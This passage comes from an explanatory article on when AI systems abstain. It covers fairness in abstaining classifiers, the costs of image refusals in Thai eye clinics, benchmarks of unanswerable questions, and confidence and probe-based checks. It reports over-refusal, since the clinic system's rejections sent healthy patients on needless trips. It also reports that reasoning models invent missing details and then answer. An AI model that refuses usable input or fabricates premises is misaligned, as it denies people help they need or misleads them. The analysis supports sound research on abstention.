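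The researchers also compared each system with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across the groups at random. The real systems did worse than this reference for the worst-off group, so the thresholds themselves added to the inequality.

The remedy that worked best was to change the predictor. When Jones and colleagues trained networks to have similar accuracy in every group, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. This training requires knowing each example's group, which designers often don't. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* describes a system that instead compares each decision with the outcomes of similar people in other groups. If a decision looks unfair but the predictor is confident, the system withholds it and gives a human reviewer the reason. If the predictor is unsure, the system reverses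 the unfair-looking decision, which is riskier than abstaining because no one reviews the new answer.

### What refusals cost in Thai eye clinics

Refusing an input only lowers coverage in a laboratory, but it can affect patients and staff in a clinic. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied these effects at eleven clinics in Thailand in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses there photographed the retinas of people with diabetes to look for damage that can lead to blindness, and had been waiting weeks for eye specialists to assess the photographs. Google's system could assess a photograph within minutes, but it refused any that didn't meet its quality standard.

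In the first six months, the system refused 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim or blurred. If every patient had one image of each eye, between 21% and 42% of patients had at least one refused, depending on how often both of a patient's images were refused.

Nurses spent time retaking photographs and were frustrated when the system refused images they felt they could read themselves. Under the study's rules, a patient whose image was refused had to see a specialist, so someone with healthy eyes could face a long trip and a day without pay. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for this reason.

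The quality standard was meant to prevent wrong diagnoses, and it may have done so. But under Chow's rule, a system needs less confidence before it answers when a refusal carries a greater loss. If the loss for an error is 10 and the trip to a specialist raises the loss for a refusal from 1 to 4, the required probability of being right drops from 90% to 60%.

The research team kept the quality check but changed what happened after a refusal. Specialists began reviewing the refused images alongside the patient's medical records, and patients no longer automatically had to travel.

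## Whether the comparison carries over to language models

The eye-screening system could assess a photograph by its lighting and focus, because no grader can find retinal damage that the picture doesn't show. But a question to a language model can be clear and correctly spelled and still have no right answer. Whether an input-only check could catch such a question depends on what is wrong with it.

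### What makes a question unanswerable

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions that a model shouldn't answer into six overlapping groups. The table shows four of them, followed by a question that has an answer the model hasn't learned. The dog question is adapted from the paper, and the others are illustrations.

| Problem | Example | What a check needs to know |
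|---|---|---|
| False premise | In what year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Peace Prize? | She never won it |
| Missing information | My vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kg. How much should I give my dog? | The dose depends on the dog's weight |
| Ambiguity | When did the Giants last win the title? | More than one team has this name |
| No known answer | How many civilisations are there in our galaxy? | Scientists haven't found out |
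| Answer unknown to this model | Which horse came third in the 1953 Grand National? | Which facts this model gets right |

The faults in the first four questions don't depend on which model answers, so in principle an input-only check could catch them all. Some are much easier to catch than others. The fault in the dog question is almost apparent from the wording alone, because a dose per kilogram is useless without a weight. The Curie question has the same form as a valid question about her physics prize, so catching its fault requires knowing which prizes she won.

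Nothing is wrong with the question about the horse, but one model may answer it correctly while another does not. The question is then out of model scope for the second model, as Guérin and colleagues use the term. A check that ignores the model can at best estimate how obscure the fact is.

The table omits two groups: subjective questions, whose answers depend on personal views, and questions about events after the model's training. The second group falls between the two types of fault, since the same question may be fine for a newer model but not for an older one. A check could compare dates, but only if it has the model's training cut-off.

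*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between "data uncertainty", when the question lacks a unique answer, and "model uncertainty", when the question has a unique answer but the model can't provide it. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. With data uncertainty, a system can ask the user for the missing information, such as the dog's weight, but with model uncertainty, as in the horse example, it should look up the answer.

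Flawed inputs can be hard for a language model to distinguish from gaps in its own knowledge. A question about an invented concept has a false premise, yet the concept may look just like a real one that rarely appears in the training data. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models' behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real ones.

### The available checks

A separate classifier can read the question before the language model runs. It is an input-only check if it was trained on human labels of which questions are answerable. Training it on a record of the model's mistakes makes it predictor-aware, even though it still reads only the question.

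Many systems retrieve documents and give them to the model along with the question. A separate program can check whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question. This is the closest equivalent of a signal quality index, since no reader can extract a date from a passage that doesn't contain it. But the model may have learned the date in training, so a system that rejects the passage may refuse a question the model would have answered correctly.

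Three other scores are forms of self-reported confidence. The simplest uses the probabilities the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. For an answer made of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the total is

$$P(\text{answer})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(w_t\mid\text{question},w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, multiplying them gives the answer a probability of about 0.68. This number can be low even when the model has the fact right, because the model splits the probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "1953" and "It was in 1953".

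Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids this problem. The system asks the same question, say, ten times with some randomness and counts how many answers have the same meaning. This requires ten runs, and it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

A model can also state its confidence as a number. Anthropic researchers tested a version of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, with encouraging results. They also trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer, before proposing one. These estimates partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there.

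Finally, a probe reads the model's hidden state, the list of internal values $h$ at some point in the text. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), the probe is a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ fitted to examples that the researchers have already marked right or wrong. Because it learns from the model's errors and uses its internal states, a probe is a predictor-aware check. It picks up only information that a weighted sum can extract.

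### An early test of a separate calibrator

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) compared softmax confidence with a separately trained check. Their model, BERT, answered questions by selecting words from a passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, such as news or trivia questions. It got 81% of SQuAD questions right but only 18% to 48% of those in the other datasets.

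The separate check, called a calibrator, is a group of decision trees that predicts whether BERT is right. It uses seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from another dataset that was not used in the test. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping a given accuracy, averaged over 20 pairs of datasets.

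| | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Calibrator without BERT's probabilities | 24.6% | 0.1% |
| Detector of unfamiliar questions | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Average probability over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Softmax confidence did worse than the calibrator because the same score corresponded to different accuracy on different sources. When BERT gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on other sources. A single threshold therefore accepted too many unfamiliar questions. Passage length helped the calibrator distinguish the sources. When all the test questions came from one source, the calibrator's advantage almost disappeared.

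The result supports checks that use information from the predictor over checks of the input alone. Without BERT's probabilities, the calibrator had only the two lengths to use and did much worse than confidence alone. The detector of unfamiliar questions also did worse, because it refused many that BERT could answer. Averaging BERT's probabilities over 30 dropout runs worked slightly better than the calibrator. A calibrator that used the dropout results did best, with 60.0% coverage at 80% accuracy.

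Kamath and colleagues also tested whether these scores can be used to detect that a passage doesn't contain the answer, using SQuAD 2.0, which adds such questions. With the best threshold, the calibrator led to the correct result on 54.0% of questions and the maximum probability on 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always making the more common choice. BERT had not trained on any unanswerable questions, and they look very much like the answerable ones. A score that ranks errors fairly well under distribution shift can therefore be nearly useless for detecting that a passage lacks the answer.

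### Benchmarks of abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They made some of the questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of a maths or science problem. Another language model classified whether each reply abstained, and its labels agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly all on one dataset of unknown facts to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even on maths problems, where the reasoning training had raised accuracy. When a problem was missing details, they often made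 them up and then solved it.

Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. A separate check could use this information. However, when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they also got more false alarms, partly because some models are trained to question themselves constantly.

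An instruction describing when not to answer made the models abstain more often without causing many more needless refusals. So some of the failures happened because the models answered too readily, not because they couldn't recognise the problem. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

Ren and colleagues had 18 somewhat newer models either answer each question or abstain and label it as flawed or beyond their own ability. The benchmark has more than 3,500 questions. A question counts as beyond a model if it has an answer but the model fails to give it. Results are F1 scores, adjusted so that flawed questions and the model's failures count equally.

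On questions about facts, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognising flawed questions and 29.0 for recognising its own limits. Ren and colleagues conclude that models can recognise flawed questions but struggle to recognise what they can't do. The scores are weaker evidence for the first claim than they seem. A program that labelled every question as flawed would score 66.7, because it would find all the flawed questions and, after the adjustment, half of its labels would be correct. Most of the models scored between 60 and 75. GPT-4o did better, with 78.2 for recognising flawed questions and 66.6 for recognising its own limits. The flawed and answerable questions about facts also came from different datasets, so a model could have told some of them apart by their style.

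A model can solve problems accurately without recognising its own limits. On maths problems, the reasoning version of the large model Qwen3-235B had an accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 78.9% for the ordinary version, but it scored 0.0 for recognising its own limits, compared with 84.8. Ren and colleagues suspect that training to solve problems makes models treat every problem as solvable. They also found that training two small models with rewards for giving the right reason on rewritten maths problems made them better at this on factual questions too, with no loss of accuracy.

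### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis tests how often leading models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Its benchmark consists of 3,000 factual questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. They have known answers, so the test concerns only the last row of the first table. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

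$$H=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November it was 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

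These rates depend on both how readily a model abstains and how well it can distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Suppose a model would get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. The table shows three ways it could behave. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
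|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 600 | 400 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Declines half at random | 300 | 200 | 500 | 29% | 10 |
| Declines half of those it would get wrong | 600 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 40 |

Declining at random requires no self-knowledge, yet it gives a lower hallucination rate than declining only the questions the model would get wrong. The denominator includes every refusal, even of questions the model could have answered. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which ranks the three behaviours more sensibly.

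The published figures are enough to estimate coverage and selective risk for three of the models, if partly right answers count as refusals.

| | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 83% | 21% |

Argon can't be declining questions at random. If it were, it would have got about 96% right had it answered every question, while the most accurate model on the October test, Claude Fable 5.1, got 68%. Argon must therefore have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. But the table doesn't show that Argon predicts its own errors better than Opus does, because the two models answer different shares of the questions. Opus might also have a low selective risk if it answered only the half it was most confident about.

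Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on an earlier version of the test, Argon got 50% of questions right with a hallucination rate of 15%, and GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a rate of 51%. Their net scores, which subtract one point for each wrong answer, were almost equal at 42 and 43. Under Chow's rule, a model facing that penalty should answer whenever it has at least a 50% chance of being right. If the penalty were three points instead, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6.

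A change between models can be more informative if accuracy doesn't fall. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Random refusals would have lowered accuracy, so the newer model probably distinguishes better between what it knows and what it doesn't. It may also know more, which could have offset the accuracy lost to some needless refusals.

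### What the question reveals and what the model adds

The table of unanswerable questions suggests that a check of the text should work better for some kinds of difficulty than for others. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a model's program will work before the model writes it. The probe's AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based only on prompt length. But length is a crude measure, and a classifier given the whole prompt might have done better than length alone.

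*HARISSA* (2026) includes such a classifier, which reads only the question and predicts whether a language model will answer correctly. Its AUC was 0.74 on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, but 0.53 on medical exam questions, barely above chance. The classifier can tell from a puzzle's wording how many steps it needs, but it can tell little from a medical question's wording about whether this model has learned the fact. On every task, the classifier did worse than a probe of the model's state after the model had read the question. Probing the state after the model had answered worked better still.

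Even so, much of what a probe detects may be the difficulty of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) probed small models partway through their reasoning, before they stated an answer. Token probabilities and six features of the question predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the other measures raised the AUC by only about 0.05.

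The study then removed difficulty as a factor by comparing a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question. A question-only check can't do better than chance on this comparison. The probe picked the correct attempt in 69% of 73 pairs (95% confidence interval 58% to 79%) when it used hidden states, and in 52% when it didn't. The sample is small, but the result suggests that hidden states contain some information about the particular answer.

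*LLM Microscope* (2025) reports that the hidden state at the first token of an answer predicts correctness about 75% of the time, while asking the model for its confidence worked poorly. The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were correct. If 70% were correct, always predicting "correct" would do nearly as well.

### Can a checker be independent?

The main argument for carrying the comparison over to language models is that an input check can be independent of the answering model's confidence. If a reasoning model makes up a dog's weight and calculates a dose from it, a separate program can still refuse because the owner never gave the weight. AbstentionBench found that training that improved accuracy also made models worse at abstaining, which makes an independent check more valuable.

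The sensor checks, however, rely on knowledge of the heart. A designer can rule out a pulse of 400 bpm but has no similar rule for what makes a question valid. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes solvable language puzzles unanswerable by deleting a single example. The puzzles still look normal, and only someone who tries to solve one will notice that something is missing.

People don't always agree on which questions are answerable. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that SelfAware, a widely used set of such questions, started with 2,858 candidates that seemed unanswerable. Only the 1,032 (36%) that three annotators all labelled unanswerable were kept. A classifier trained on these questions learns from the clear cases and may do much worse on less clear ones.

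This objection is weaker in fields with formal rules. A dose in milligrams per kilogram has to be multiplied by a weight, and a set of equations with too few conditions has no unique solution. A short program can detect a missing weight or too few conditions and give the reason for each refusal, much as the rules of Orphanidou and colleagues do for a pulse signal, but it can't assess the question about Marie Curie.

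Judging a wider range of questions requires a checker that understands them, often another language model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) gives some support for using one. The researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, partly because Qwen knew more of the answers. But Llama had no advantage in predicting its own results even when the researchers hid the answers, which suggests that it had little private knowledge of its own limits.

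*Masked by Consensus* (2026) argues that this kind of test can hide such knowledge when two models tend to fail on the same questions. If they are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, a model that perfectly predicts its own failures can apply the same predictions to the other model and be right 90% of the time, without knowing anything specific to that model. A fairer test would use the remaining 10%, where one model succeeds and the other fails.

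Failures shared by the answering model and the checker can help or hurt error detection, depending on how the checker works. Suppose the answering model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the checker would give the same wrong answer to 100 of them. If the checker works out its own answer and compares it with the model's, it will approve all 100 errors, as in the earlier calculation of shared misses. If the checker has instead learned which questions models tend to get wrong, the overlap helps it flag those errors.

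A designer can also reduce the overlap by giving the checker information that the answering model doesn't have, just as an accelerometer provides information that a pulse sensor lacks. For the Curie question, the checker could look up her prizes in a database instead of relying on a second model's memory.
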